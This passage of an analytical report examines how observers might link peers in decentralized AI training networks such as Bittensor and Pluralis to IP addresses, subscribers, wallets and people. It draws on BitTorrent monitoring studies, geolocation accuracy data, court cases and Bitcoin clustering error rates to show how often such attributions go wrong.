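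In August 2007, machines at the University of Washington collected data on 55,523 BitTorrent swarms. They asked trackers for lists of peers' addresses but never uploaded or downloaded any part of a file. The university still received 122 copyright infringement notices about them. The trackers had added the machines to the lists when they made their requests, and companies that searched for infringers on behalf of copyright holders had treated being listed as proof of infringement.

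In May 2008, the researchers tried to attract notices. Some trackers let a client register an address other than its own, a feature meant for users behind proxies. The researchers registered the addresses of three networked printers, a wireless access point and a desktop computer, which they controlled and which were not running BitTorrent. Of the 281 notices that followed, nine were against the printers, four against the access point and five against the desktop computer. The other 263 concerned the machines that had sent the requests.

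Bystanders received few false accusations because few trackers accepted substitute addresses, so the planted addresses appeared in only 5.2% of swarms. Two other planted addresses had no machine behind them and received no notices. The companies may have checked whether a machine responded, but two addresses are too few to tell. All 281 notices were wrong, but the experiment could only produce wrong notices, so we can't tell from it what share of notices were wrong in general.

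A peer list can be wrong even when nobody cheats. Piatek and colleagues describe a student who closes a laptop in a café while BitTorrent is running. The tracker keeps the laptop's address on its list for perhaps half an hour. If the café's network gives that address to another customer during this time, a monitor that checks the tracker records the wrong person. An accurate time stamp makes this error worse, because the internet provider can then identify the second customer with confidence. The useful time is when the peer was last active, which a list may not include.

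Bittensor does not check the addresses on its list, so a printer's address could appear there too. Unlike a tracker's list, the chain would show which hotkey published the false address.

### What a connection adds

The simplest direct check is whether an address accepts a connection, but it is weak. Kiffer and colleagues scanned the ordinary (IPv4) internet on Bitcoin's usual port and found 428,751 addresses that accepted connections. Only 9,093 of them, about 2%, then replied as Bitcoin nodes do. Many of the rest were web servers.

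A correct reply in the network's protocol is much better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the machine contributes to training. *The Unbearable Lightness of Monitoring*, by Chothia, Cova and colleagues, studied 1,033 BitTorrent swarms over two years to find out how copyright monitors gathered evidence. It tested for direct monitoring in only 66 of the swarms, by joining them with modified clients and logging every message.

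In BitTorrent, connected peers tell each other which pieces of the file they have. An ordinary downloader reports more pieces over time. Chothia and colleagues found 856 addresses, spread over six network operators, where peers behaved in a way that a real downloader could not. These peers always claimed to have about half the file, in pieces that looked randomly chosen, and sometimes no longer listed pieces they had claimed earlier. They appeared only in swarms for popular copyrighted files, and 593 of the addresses were already on a public blocklist of suspected monitors. The peers were probably monitors, though nobody has confirmed it.

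None of these suspected monitors requested a piece of the file. At most, they learned that BitTorrent software was running at an address and that it reported having certain pieces. Such a report is weak evidence without the data, since the monitors were sending made-up reports themselves. Chothia and colleagues doubted that a copyright company could prove file sharing this way.

The method also missed most of the swarm. The suspected monitors only made outgoing connections, so they could examine only peers that accepted incoming ones, which were 16% of peers in 2009 and 7% in 2011. A monitor can reach more peers by waiting for them to connect to it, but this is slow. Downloading from each peer also uses more traffic. Piatek and colleagues estimated that directly checking one month of their own observations would have taken 25 terabytes, compared with 2.5 terabytes for reading the lists.

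### What carries over to training

Training swarms are small enough to list easily. In Celestia, which is comparable in size with 138 active nodes, a typical peer list covered more than a third of the network. On IPFS, querying one node took about two seconds. At that speed, a crawler that queried one node at a time would take about 11 minutes to cover all 330 contributor nodes of Pluralis-8B, and fewer than 330 were online at any moment.

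An observer of a training run could also check every peer directly by connecting to it several times a day. Direct checks take far more resources on BitTorrent, where they involve downloading from millions of peers.

How stale the list is depends on the network's design. Agora's directory drops absent nodes quickly, so it should resemble Celestia's, where nearly all the listed nodes were live. Bittensor's address list doesn't expire entries this way and is more like Bitcoin's. NAT should hide few of Agora's nodes, because the system requires them to have public addresses and accept connections. NAT could hide more nodes in networks that rely on relays, such as Psyche.

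Joining a training network is harder than joining BitTorrent, where a laptop was enough. The gatekeeper in Pluralis-8B checked each node's software and rejected slow connections. Avraham and colleagues calculated that a contributor would need 113 to 186 megabits per second, depending on the number format. It is unclear whether an outsider could read the directory without the gatekeeper's approval. An observer would have paid about $1,200 a day to rent the GPUs needed to join Covenant-72B as a full peer, at the price Cruz gives, but anyone could read that run's storage buckets.

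A directory of a training run also includes machines that contribute nothing, or that belong to the company in charge. In Agora, the "trainers", which carry data between the GPU machines (the "workers"), don't need a GPU themselves. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model itself and let contributors join only the middle. New contributors started with out-of-date parameters. To catch up, they spent 400 training steps only receiving updates and another 100 processing text without affecting the shared parameters. Their addresses were in the directory throughout.

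The entries carry a tag for this catch-up phase, so a careful observer could allow for it. Workers also publish their own counts of the samples they have processed, like the progress reports in BitTorrent.

Training allows a stronger direct test of contribution than most BitTorrent monitors used. When an Agora trainer sends a batch to a worker, it gets back the result of running that batch through the worker's layers. Someone operating a trainer, which requires the gatekeeper's approval, would therefore have good evidence that the machine at the worker's address, or another machine behind it, had done part of the calculation.

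In Covenant-72B, a pseudo-gradient in the bucket registered to a hotkey shows that whoever controls the bucket delivered a particular result in a particular round. It is hard for a peer to get a good score from the validator without real training, unless it copies someone else's work. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer designs in which other nodes check the work through cryptographic proofs. A signed pseudo-gradient that passes such tests is far better evidence of contribution than a peer's name on a list.

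But the proof is tied to a key, and it may arrive without the peer's IP address. Cloudflare's storage and Psyche's relays stand between the peer and the recipient, and a gossiped message may come from a neighbour that is only passing it on. An observer can therefore have a reliable record of work under one key and a reliable list of live addresses without knowing which address goes with that key.

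An observer can link a peer's address to its key and its work over a direct connection if the peer proves that it holds the key and then delivers its own result under that key. In Psyche, other peers are well placed to make this link because peers dial one another by key. The address may still belong to a VPN or a rented server.

### How many flagged addresses would be wrong

In a hypothetical example, an observer has a list of 500 addresses from a training network, of which 24 belong to real contributors. Covenant-72B averaged roughly 24 active peers, and 24 out of 500 is about 5%, close to the 4% of Bitcoin addresses that were active. The other 476 addresses are old entries, observers, company machines and bystanders. The observer applies a test that flags 95% of contributors and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

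The test flags 0.95 × 24 = 22.8 contributors and 0.02 × 476 = 9.5 others, or 32.3 addresses in all. The share of flagged addresses that belong to no contributor is

9.5 / (9.5 + 22.8) ≈ 29%.

A test that sounds 95% or 98% accurate is thus wrong about nearly three in ten of the addresses it flags, because non-contributors outnumber contributors by about 20 to one and even a small error rate among them produces many errors. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

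| Change to the example | Contributors flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 9.5 | 29% |
| The list has 60 addresses | 22.8 | 0.7 | 3% |
| The list has 5,000 addresses | 22.8 | 99.5 | 81% |
| The test wrongly flags 0.5% instead of 2% | 22.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| The test cannot reach half of the contributors | 11.4 | 9.5 | 46% |
| Each address must pass a second, independent test | 21.7 | 0.2 | 1% |

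Collecting more addresses makes the result worse unless the new ones include more contributors. An observer who merges several months of old lists could end up with mostly false flags. It is better to drop stale entries before testing, as Kademlia tables do automatically. Overlooking contributors also raises the share of errors, because it reduces the number of correct flags but not the number of false ones.

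The last row shows the best result, but it assumes that the two tests make errors independently. Suppose the first test checks for an open port and the second for a correct reply from the training software. A research group that runs the software to watch the swarm will pass both, as will a contributor's node that is still catching up. If all 9.5 false flags came from machines like these, the second test would remove none of them, and the share of errors would rise slightly, to 31%, because the test would also miss a few real contributors. To be useful, the second test has to make errors for different reasons than the first. It could, for instance, check whether the machine returns a valid training result.

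Nobody has published these error rates for a training network. The operator of a gated run could measure them, since its admission records show who took part. An outside researcher could, with the network's consent, run a few peers and a few idle machines and count how many of each the test flags. A researcher would need to test about 150 idle machines with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the test wrongly flags fewer than 2% of non-contributors. This follows from a standard statistical rule that, when there are no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about three divided by the number of trials. If the test made no errors on only ten machines, its error rate could still be above 20%.

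The 29% is also an average over all flagged addresses, and other facts can change the odds for a particular address. A peer in Covenant-72B needs data-centre GPUs, so a flagged address at a company that rents them out is more likely to be a real peer than one on a mobile phone network. In a swarm of consumer GPUs, a home connection would not be a reason for doubt.

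## From an IP address to a subscriber or organisation

If an observer knows that a training peer was running at a certain IP address, public records can show which company holds the address and roughly where it is in use. The customer's name, however, is in that company's private records.

The measurements below cover ordinary internet connections and servers, and most of the court cases concern BitTorrent. No court seems to have ruled on identifying someone who took part in a training run.

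### What registries and location databases show

Five regional registries hand out blocks of IP addresses to internet providers, hosting companies, universities and other organisations, and publish who holds each block. Anyone can look up an address and find the holder's name, a contact for complaints and usually a country. The holder is normally the internet provider for a home connection and the hosting company for a rented server. A university or large firm may hold its own block, in which case the entry gives the organisation whose network the peer is using.

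These entries can mislead because a holder may lease a block to another company without updating the register, and the listed country may be that of the holder's head office. To locate routers, *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) uses two other clues that operators publish: geofeeds, which list where an operator uses its blocks, and the names operators give their machines, which often contain a city or airport code.

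Commercial geolocation databases use such clues to assign a location to each range of addresses. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these databases on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using measurement devices and schools whose positions were known. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. The databases placed fewer than 1% of addresses in the wrong country, but errors within a country were common in some regions.

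| Region | Share of locations wrong by more than 100 km, across the four databases |
|---|---|
| Europe | 9–20% |
| Americas | 8–22% |
| Oceania | 43–46% |
| Asia | 53–61% |
| Africa | 66–72% |

Much of the error comes from databases assigning one location to a whole range of addresses. About 70% of the ranges on mobile networks covered places more than 100 km apart. One database, MaxMind, also gives an error radius for each location, but the true position was outside that radius in 51% of cases. Nabi and colleagues left out any school address that appeared at more than one school, so the errors may be larger still for shared addresses.

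Even the best of these results is too imprecise to identify a street address. A circle with a radius of 3 km covers about 28 square kilometres, an area that holds about 113,000 people in a city with 4,000 residents per square kilometre. Half of the IP addresses lie outside the circle.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) is a closer comparison for rented servers. It tested six databases on public diagnostic servers that network operators run, and the best database placed 78.3% of them in the right city. But a correct answer gives the location of the data centre, and the person renting the GPUs may live on another continent.

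### Home connections

An internet provider has a log of which customer's line had which IP address and when, which public databases lack. Because home IP addresses change, the log is useful only to someone who knows exactly when the peer was active.

Suppose a peer in Berlin answers at 20:30 Universal Time on a winter evening, and the observer records the local time, 21:30, without the time zone. At 21:00 Universal Time, the provider reassigns the address to another household. If the provider reads 21:30 as Universal Time, it will name the second household even though its log is accurate.

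The port matters when several customers share an address at the same moment. Because the older type of internet address (IPv4) is scarce, many providers use carrier-grade NAT, which lets hundreds of customers share one public address, much as a home router does for the devices in one household. Suppose a provider puts 64 customers behind one address and gives each of them a block of 1,000 ports. An observer who recorded only the address and time could narrow a connection to those 64 customers, while also recording the port would narrow it to one.

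The port has to be the outer one, which the provider logs and the other side sees in a direct connection. A port that a peer has written into a public list may instead be the one its software uses inside the home, and the provider may be unable to match that port to anyone.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) searched for addresses shared on this scale in the logs of a company that delivers web content worldwide. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households follows a smooth daily curve. The researchers picked out addresses with such a curve, using a threshold that groups of about 75 subscribers consistently passed. Fewer than 2% of active IPv4 addresses met the threshold, but they produced over 40% of the traffic, and their share was rising.

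Carrier-grade NAT usually blocks incoming connections, which keeps most of the people behind it out of networks such as Agora. It therefore does not follow that 40% of home contributors are hidden among other subscribers sharing their IP address. The number of subscribers sharing an address also varies. *A Multi-perspective Analysis of Carrier-Grade NAT Deployment* (2016) found more than 500 installations, with very different configurations.

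An assessor with access to the contributor's line can test whether the home router or the provider is translating addresses. Bagnulo and Claffy (2017), in *Tracking the Big NAT across Europe and the U.S*, ran such a test from inside 5,121 connections. The results were correct for every line that four providers checked.

IPv6, the newer type of address, removes most of this cover. A provider typically gives each home its own block of IPv6 addresses, and Hsu and colleagues found that home providers rarely share these blocks among customers, though some mobile networks do. If a contributor's computer uses both types of address, its IPv6 address could single out the household even when hundreds of customers share the IPv4 address.

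### When the logs are gone

Providers delete these logs after a while. Comcast, a large US provider, keeps them for 180 days, according to TorrentFreak's *Film Companies “Piggyback” on Other Lawsuits to Unmask BitTorrent Pirates* (2026). An address that a peer published on Bittensor two years ago is still in the chain's history, but a provider with Comcast's policy would have deleted the assignment logs that show which customer had it then.

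A subscriber's details may survive in the records of earlier lawsuits. The adult film company Strike 3 Holdings sues thousands of BitTorrent users a year, and in many of these cases the provider has already handed over a name. Other film companies noticed that some of the IP addresses they were pursuing had appeared in Strike 3's lawsuits. The 180 days had passed, so they asked for the details that Comcast had given Strike 3. A US magistrate judge refused in April 2026 because nothing showed that Comcast still had them. The judge allowed the request in June, after Comcast indicated that it keeps legal documents for longer. Courts granted the same kind of request in at least four lawsuits.

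The old name may belong to the wrong customer. In some of these cases, the two alleged infringements were weeks apart, long enough for the address to move to another household. The film companies argued that a matching part of the BitTorrent peer ID showed it was the same person. TorrentFreak points out that most of that part only identifies the version of the program, which leaves three characters to tell users apart. If those characters were random, two users would match by chance once in 4,096 cases. But the program normally creates a new ID at every start, so a match weeks later may mean that the characters aren't random. A training peer that signs with the same saved key on both dates would be much stronger evidence that it was the same participant, although somebody could have copied the key, as with Gensyn's identity files.

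### Rented servers

A hosting company's records can be more informative than an internet provider's, because they cover the account as well as the address. At Cruz's price, renting the GPUs for one Covenant-72B peer for 30 days costs about $36,000. A customer who spends that much probably has a contract or invoices in a company's name. Someone who rents one consumer GPU for an evening may have only an email address and a prepaid balance on file.

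The time and port of a connection also matter when identifying who rented a server. A cloud company can give a server's address to a new customer minutes after the old one shuts the server down. On some GPU marketplaces, several customers rent parts of the same machine and share its address, each with a separate range of ports.

The records these companies must keep depend on the country. Since 2022, India has required data centres and cloud companies to keep customers' verified names, contact details and assigned IP addresses for at least five years after the contract ends. China requires network operators to check users' real identities. In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, but it seems never to have finalised the rule. In May 2025, the department warned cloud companies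 that they may need a licence if they know a customer is training a model for military use in China. American companies must also avoid serving people under sanctions, which gives them a reason to collect names. The EU has no general requirement for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

Resale can hide the user even where every company keeps good records. Suppose a data centre rents machines to a GPU marketplace, the marketplace rents one to a service that runs training software for others, and the service runs it for a contributor. The public registry shows the data centre, but only the service has any record of the contributor. An investigator needs records from all three companies, possibly in three countries, and the search fails if any one of them has deleted its logs or never collected a name.

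Hosting companies also rent machines to services that carry other people's traffic. Of the traffic from heavily shared addresses that Hsu and colleagues measured, 14% came from cloud companies, largely because of proxy services. An address in a data centre may thus belong to a rented GPU, or to a proxy in front of a GPU in somebody's bedroom. (What VPN companies record about their customers is a separate problem.)

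### Why a subscriber is not necessarily the user

The leading US case is Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales (2018), in which a film company sued the subscriber of an IP address that somebody had used to share its film. The subscriber ran an adult foster care home, where other people could use the connection. The federal appeals court for the western states held that being the subscriber is not enough to support a reasonable inference that someone is the infringer, and that the film company had to allege "something more".

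To link a subscriber to the downloads, later courts have looked at what was downloaded and at the subscriber's circumstances. *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (Lee, 2026) compares several of these cases. In 2021 a court let a claim go ahead because the downloads matched interests the subscriber had shown on social media. In 2025 another did so because the downloads related to the defendant's career, which pointed to him rather than his wife. But in 2019 a court found long use of an IP address insufficient against a 75-year-old with basic computer skills who lived in an apartment complex.

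These rulings concern what a plaintiff must allege for a lawsuit to continue, which is less than what they must prove to win. A subscriber's tastes can't help identify them as they might in a case about films, because all the peers in a training run work on the same model. The additional evidence would have to connect the subscriber to the peer's key, rewards or machine. Owning a suitable GPU would be only weak evidence if several people in the household use it.

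### When a provider has to give a name

In the United States, a copyright holder usually sues an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the court for a subpoena, an order that makes the provider identify the subscriber. Strike 3 filed 4,088 lawsuits in 2025, nearly all against people it knew only by an IP address, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3's Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025*. That year, the appeals court that decided Cobbler Nevada ruled out a faster method in which the copyright holder gets a subpoena without suing.

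A subpoena of this kind requires a legal claim. Copyright holders have one when somebody shares their films. A researcher or journalist who wants to know who trains a model has no such claim, and lending a computer to a training run is not alone an offence under any of the AI laws described earlier. The thousands of successful subpoenas against BitTorrent users are therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could unmask a training contributor. A separate accusation, such as a breach of sanctions or the use of stolen GPUs, could provide the necessary claim.

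In the EU, the main question has been what safeguards authorities must provide before linking an address to a name. In April 2024, the Court of Justice decided La Quadrature du Net (C-470/21), which concerned a French agency that warns people about illegal file sharing. Copyright holders collect addresses in peer-to-peer networks, and the agency obtains the subscribers' names from internet providers. The Court allowed this for ordinary criminal offences, without a judge's approval in each case, because the address may be the only lead an investigator has.

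The ruling set conditions, however. Providers must keep identity data strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can use them to build a detailed picture of a person's private life. Before the agency links the same person to files for a third time, a court or independent body must review the case, because several titles together could reveal something as private as a political opinion. The ruling covers public authorities that are investigating offences and does not create a general right to obtain names.

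In R v Bykovets (2024), Canada's Supreme Court held by five votes to four that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address. Police investigating fraudulent online purchases had asked a payment company for the IP addresses involved, received two, and then got a court order for the subscribers' names. The majority held that the request for the IP addresses was itself a search, for which the police needed prior authorisation. The dissenting judges thought the order for the names was enough protection.

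Bykovets limits the police but not private researchers. It is also unclear how far the ruling would protect contributors to a training run, because the police in that case asked a company for addresses that were not public. A training peer sends its address to strangers and sometimes publishes it on a blockchain. A court might hold that the contributor has therefore given up any expectation of privacy, or that the expectation remains because people who join a training run don't expect the police to collect addresses there.

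### Providers in other countries

A court can normally compel only companies within its jurisdiction. When the provider is abroad, the traditional route is for one government to request the data from the other. This can take many months, so a log kept for 180 days may be deleted before the request is completed. Under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, countries can ask one another to preserve data while the formal request is under way, but this helps only if they ask before the provider deletes the data.

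Newer laws shorten the process for criminal cases. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to produce data they control, even when it is stored abroad. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a provider in another to produce data directly, normally within ten days, and the rules also cover foreign companies that serve customers in the EU. Both sets of rules therefore apply to the records of a contributor who rents from a large American cloud company in Frankfurt. A contributor who rents from a small host in a country outside these arrangements is harder to identify, unless another company's payment or log-in records reveal who they are.

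### Strike 3 v. Meta

A pending lawsuit shows how hard it can be to attribute addresses to an organisation, even with years of records. In July 2025, Strike 3 and another film company, Counterlife Media, sued Meta, alleging that it had downloaded their films through BitTorrent to train AI models. Meta denies this.

The plaintiffs started with 47 IP addresses belonging to Meta, which they say someone used to download their films 157 times between 2018 and 2025. That is about 22 downloads a year, which employees or visitors could easily reach. The original complaint alleged 6,008 downloads in all, so under 3% came from Meta's own addresses. The rest came from seven other address ranges and one home connection, and the plaintiffs had to infer that Meta was behind those.

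The plaintiffs linked the outside address ranges to Meta by looking for similar behaviour. On 27 December 2022, for example, two of the outside ranges downloaded "Dragon Wars" and "Dragonball" while one of Meta's addresses downloaded "Dragon Ball Super Hero". On another day, outside addresses and one of Meta's downloaded episodes of the same television series out of order. Some addresses also switched to Russian or Chinese file names on the same day. The plaintiffs say that six of the ranges are six private cloud networks that, according to testimony in a separate lawsuit, Meta had used to download books for training.

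On 11 June 2026, Judge Lee refused to dismiss the case. She found that the matches supported a reasonable inference that Meta controlled the addresses and used an algorithm to collect files, which met the test from Cobbler Nevada. On a motion to dismiss, a court must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. Lee did not find that Meta had downloaded the films, and she called objections to the plaintiffs' method premature.

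Those objections matter a great deal for the eventual answer. If a word appears in 1% of file names and an unrelated group of addresses downloads 200 files in a day, the chance that at least one of them contains the word is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

A search through years of downloads for any shared word on any day will produce many matches by chance. The simultaneous changes of language and the nearly identical obscure files are harder to explain as coincidence. A fair test would apply the same search to unrelated addresses that download just as much and count the matches.

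The home connection shows that the subscriber and the user can be different people. Meta confirmed in its answer to an expanded complaint that the subscriber was the father of a man who worked for the company, according to TorrentFreak's *Meta Confirms ‘Data Engineer’ is Behind Key IP Address*. The plaintiffs allege that the downloads stopped when the son's first contract ended. If so, that would suggest the son was the user, but not that he was acting for his employer.

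A second home connection came up in late August. The plaintiffs had obtained the subscriber's name in a routine lawsuit and say he is a Meta executive. Van der Sar reports in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific ‘John Doe’ Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive* that they recorded nearly 20,000 files there and argue that this is too many for personal use. They also say the first infringement they recorded at that IP address came hours after they complained to Meta about its corporate IP addresses. Meta replied that nothing tied the downloads to the company. It later said the person had left before the alleged downloads, which the plaintiffs dispute.

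Van der Sar reports in *Meta Employees ‘Interacted’ With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows* that Meta's own search found several employees who appear to have viewed or opened the plaintiffs' films. Meta says it has no evidence that these employees downloaded the films through BitTorrent, and that none of the activity was authorised or related to AI training. It also says that most of the alleged downloads came from third parties' addresses, and that most of its own addresses on the list belonged to an internet service that it had bought, offered to the public and phased out in 2019. If so, those addresses were registered to Meta but used by members of the public. However, the closed service could not explain the downloads that the plaintiffs date to 2022 and 2023.

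The rulings since June have been procedural. Lee declined to link the second home connection to the main case but left the plaintiffs free to ask again. On 15 October a magistrate judge allowed them to disclose the subscriber's name for that purpose. The trial is due in February 2028. Meta's internal records of which machines used the addresses, and who controlled them, could settle the question better than matching file names.

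## From a wallet address to a person

Payments can also link a peer to a person, without relying on an internet provider's logs. A paid contributor leaves a public record of income that starts at registration and often ends at an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The record doesn't expire, but it contains keys rather than names, and one person can hold dozens of keys.

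Two of the studies below measured Bittensor. The research on grouping addresses by owner is mostly about Bitcoin, and none of the court cases concerns a training network.

### What the ledger records

To earn rewards on a Bittensor subnet, a contributor registers a hotkey, which normally costs some TAO, the network's currency. The hotkey then occupies one of the subnet's slots. Anyone can follow its scores, rewards and stake (the tokens locked behind it), as well as transfers in and out of the coldkey that owns it. A new block appears every 12 seconds, so this activity can be timed precisely.

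Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, downloaded daily snapshots of this record from a public data service, so they didn't have to contact any peers. The 6,664,830 snapshots run from March 2023 to February 2025 and cover 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets, an average of 55 per wallet. Each snapshot gives the time, the block number, and the wallet's stake, reward and performance score.

The number of people behind these wallets is hard to estimate. Lui and Sun don't specify whether a wallet means a hotkey or a coldkey. They note that a wallet is either a miner (Bittensor's name for a peer that does the work) or a validator in a given subnet, but not both. This fits hotkeys better, because one coldkey can own both a miner and a validator in the same subnet. If they did count hotkeys, someone who ran ten miners would appear as ten wallets. Counting coldkeys would fix that, but one person can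 also create any number of coldkeys. A coldkey count can also be too low, since a company's whole staff may work under one coldkey.

Some wallets were miners in one subnet and validators in another. As a result, Lui and Sun's counts of 106,839 miners and 37,642 validators add up to 144,481, which is 22,914 more than the number of wallets.

Slots don't identify people any better. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) gives a limit of 256 participants per subnet. If the same limit applied during the earlier study, the 64 subnets had room for 16,384 participants at a time, less than a seventh of the wallets that passed through. Most slots must therefore have changed hands, usually because a newcomer replaced a miner with low rewards. A year of records for "slot 37" may combine the histories of several unrelated contributors. Following the hotkey is more reliable, although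 its owner can sell or share it without leaving a trace on the chain.

This uncertainty affects conclusions about who controls a subnet, as well as conclusions about privacy. Lui and Sun found that fewer than 2% of wallets held a majority of the stake in most subnets, and treated this as the share of participants who would have to collude to take control. If some of the largest wallets have the same owner, even fewer people would have to collude.

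### Following a reward to an exchange

Suppose a contributor's hotkey earns 12 TAO in a month, worth about $4,100 at the March 2026 price that Maymin gives. Since February 2025, each subnet has had its own token, so the contributor receives subnet tokens and swaps them for TAO in a public pool on the chain. The contributor then sends the TAO to an exchange and sells it for dollars.

| Step | What an observer can learn | What the observer needs |
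|---|---|---|
| The hotkey earns subnet tokens | Amount and time of each reward | Public ledger |
| The observer looks up the hotkey's owner | The coldkey and its other hotkeys | Public ledger |
| The contributor swaps the tokens for TAO | Amount, price and time | Public ledger |
| The coldkey sends 12 TAO to a deposit address | Which exchange received the money | Public ledger, and a way to recognise the exchange's address |
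| The exchange credits a customer | The customer's name, bank account and log-in records | The exchange's records, normally through a legal request |
| The observer asks whether the customer ran the peer | The person who made the decisions | Evidence from outside the ledger |

The fourth step already involves some inference. Exchanges often give each customer a separate deposit address and later move the money to a large central account. Analytics companies sell lists of these central accounts, so an observer may recognise the exchange from where the 12 TAO goes next. The ledger doesn't show which customer the deposit address belongs to.

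The fifth step requires a legal request unless the exchange leaks its data or the contributor has revealed the link. Some contributors reveal it on purpose. Bittensor lets the owner of a coldkey attach a name and website to it, and validators have a reason to do this because they want other people's stake.

Exchanges in the United States and the EU must verify their customers' identities and generally have to keep the records for at least five years. These records may therefore still identify who received a two-year-old reward, long after an internet provider has deleted its logs. A request to an exchange is also easier to get right, because it can cite an exact transaction instead of a time and port that might identify the wrong household.

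In United States v. Gratkowski (2020), a federal appeals court held that investigators didn't need a warrant to analyse Bitcoin's public ledger or to get a customer's records from the exchange Coinbase; a subpoena was enough for the records. Private researchers and journalists usually can't get a subpoena for exchange records, just as they usually can't for internet providers' records. Tax authorities get some information without having to request it about a specific person. US exchanges have had to report customers' sales since 2025, and EU rules have required exchanges to collect similar data since January 2026. These reports don't normally connect a customer to a hotkey.

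A contributor who never sells rewards may still be traceable through the funds used to pay for registration. Newcomers need TAO to register, and many buy their first TAO on an exchange.

The customer the exchange names may not be the contributor. In the earlier example, one person pays for a server that another operates. If the operator repays the payer by sending TAO to the payer's deposit address at an exchange, even an accurate trace from the operator's hotkey would end at the payer's name.

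### How clustering works on Bitcoin

Often the wallet of interest has no transactions with an exchange, but another wallet with the same owner does. Investigators can look for such wallets using address clustering. The best-known early study, *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn et al., 2013), combined two rules for grouping Bitcoin addresses.

Bitcoin wallets hold separate amounts at separate addresses. Suppose Alice has 0.3 bitcoin at address A and 0.5 at address B, and wants to pay a shop 0.7. Her wallet spends both amounts in one transaction, which requires the private keys of both addresses. Under the shared-input rule, an observer can infer that A and B probably have the same owner. If a later transaction spends from both B and a third address, C, the observer can add C to the group.

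The second rule uses the change from a transaction. Alice has 0.1 bitcoin left over (ignoring the fee), which her wallet normally sends to a new address, D. An observer who can tell the change from the payment can add D to Alice's group. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Androulaki and colleagues seem to have been the first to state this rule formally. They called change addresses "shadow addresses".

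Neither rule produces a name, so Meiklejohn and colleagues got names by making 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and gambling sites. Each transaction revealed an address that belonged to a known company, and clustering let them apply the company's name to the other addresses in the group. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) reports that police now use clustering widely to trace illicit funds, and examines whether the shared-input rule is reliable enough for that work.

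### How often clustering errs

A clustering rule can miss some of an owner's addresses or group them with someone else's. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) reports that the shared-input rule alone can identify more than 69% of the addresses in the wallets of lightweight clients, which are programs that don't store the whole blockchain. The rule could therefore miss up to about three in ten of those addresses. The figure doesn't measure how often the rule groups addresses that belong to different people.

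False links are worse for a contributor, because they can attach someone else's activity to the contributor's name. They arise when several people fund one transaction together, each signing only for their own coins. Services called coinjoins arrange such transactions. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) found the same problem on Cardano, which also keeps separate amounts at separate addresses. Transactions with inputs from different users probably created the "superclusters" in its results, in which a series of false links merged many owners into one.

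The change rule is less reliable, and its accuracy varies greatly with how an observer identifies the change. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested many versions of the rule against transactions in which the change was known. The table converts four of its results into numbers per 1,000 transactions, assuming each has one payment and one change output.

| How the observer picks out the change | Right | Wrong | Share of guesses that are wrong |
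|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner later spends it with the same time-lock setting | 307 | 3 | 1% |
| The other amount is a round number | 467 | 12 | 3% |
| It goes to the same type of address as the inputs | 237 | 31 | 12% |
| Its owner later spends it in a transaction with the same number of outputs | 283 | 129 | 31% |

In the remaining transactions, the rule made no guess. Even the round-number rule, which looks accurate, becomes risky when an analyst uses it repeatedly, because a single wrong guess can add another person's entire history to a group of addresses. If a group depends on 50 of the rule's guesses and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.975^50, or about 28%.

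### United States v. Sterlingov

Roman Sterlingov stood trial in Washington for running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoins to make them harder to trace. The prosecution's experts used Reactor, a program from the analytics company Chainalysis. Reactor attributed more than 900,000 addresses to the service, according to *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). It combines the shared-input rule with rules based on the habits of particular services, and with outside information such as leaks and court documents.

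The defence called this "junk science" with no peer review and no known error rate. Fortune (2024) reported that the defence's expert, Jonelle Still of the rival company CipherTrace, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), Judge Randolph Moss agreed that some of the rules had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors. He still admitted the evidence because he found substantial support for the program's reliability, and he left the jury free to doubt it.

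The support for Reactor's attributions varies in strength. An FBI analyst testified that investigators regularly subpoena exchanges and find that their records match Reactor's attributions. This is a good test, but only for addresses that belong to exchanges. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) describes another check, in which the FBI sent money through Bitcoin Fog and identified five of its addresses by hand. Reactor had found four of them, but five addresses are too few to estimate an error rate. A Chainalysis witness said she knew of no false positives, but she would have learned of one only if somebody had checked the attribution and told her.

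The most precise figure came in secret from a cooperating defendant, who reviewed a set of clustered addresses and confirmed 99.9146% of them. If the same rate held for Bitcoin Fog, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses would be wrong. An error that small hardly affects an estimate of how much money a service handled, but it matters a great deal to an outsider whose address is wrongly included. The figure is also a poor guide to how accurately the program would cluster the addresses of a training contributor with three wallets, whose few transactions give it much less data.

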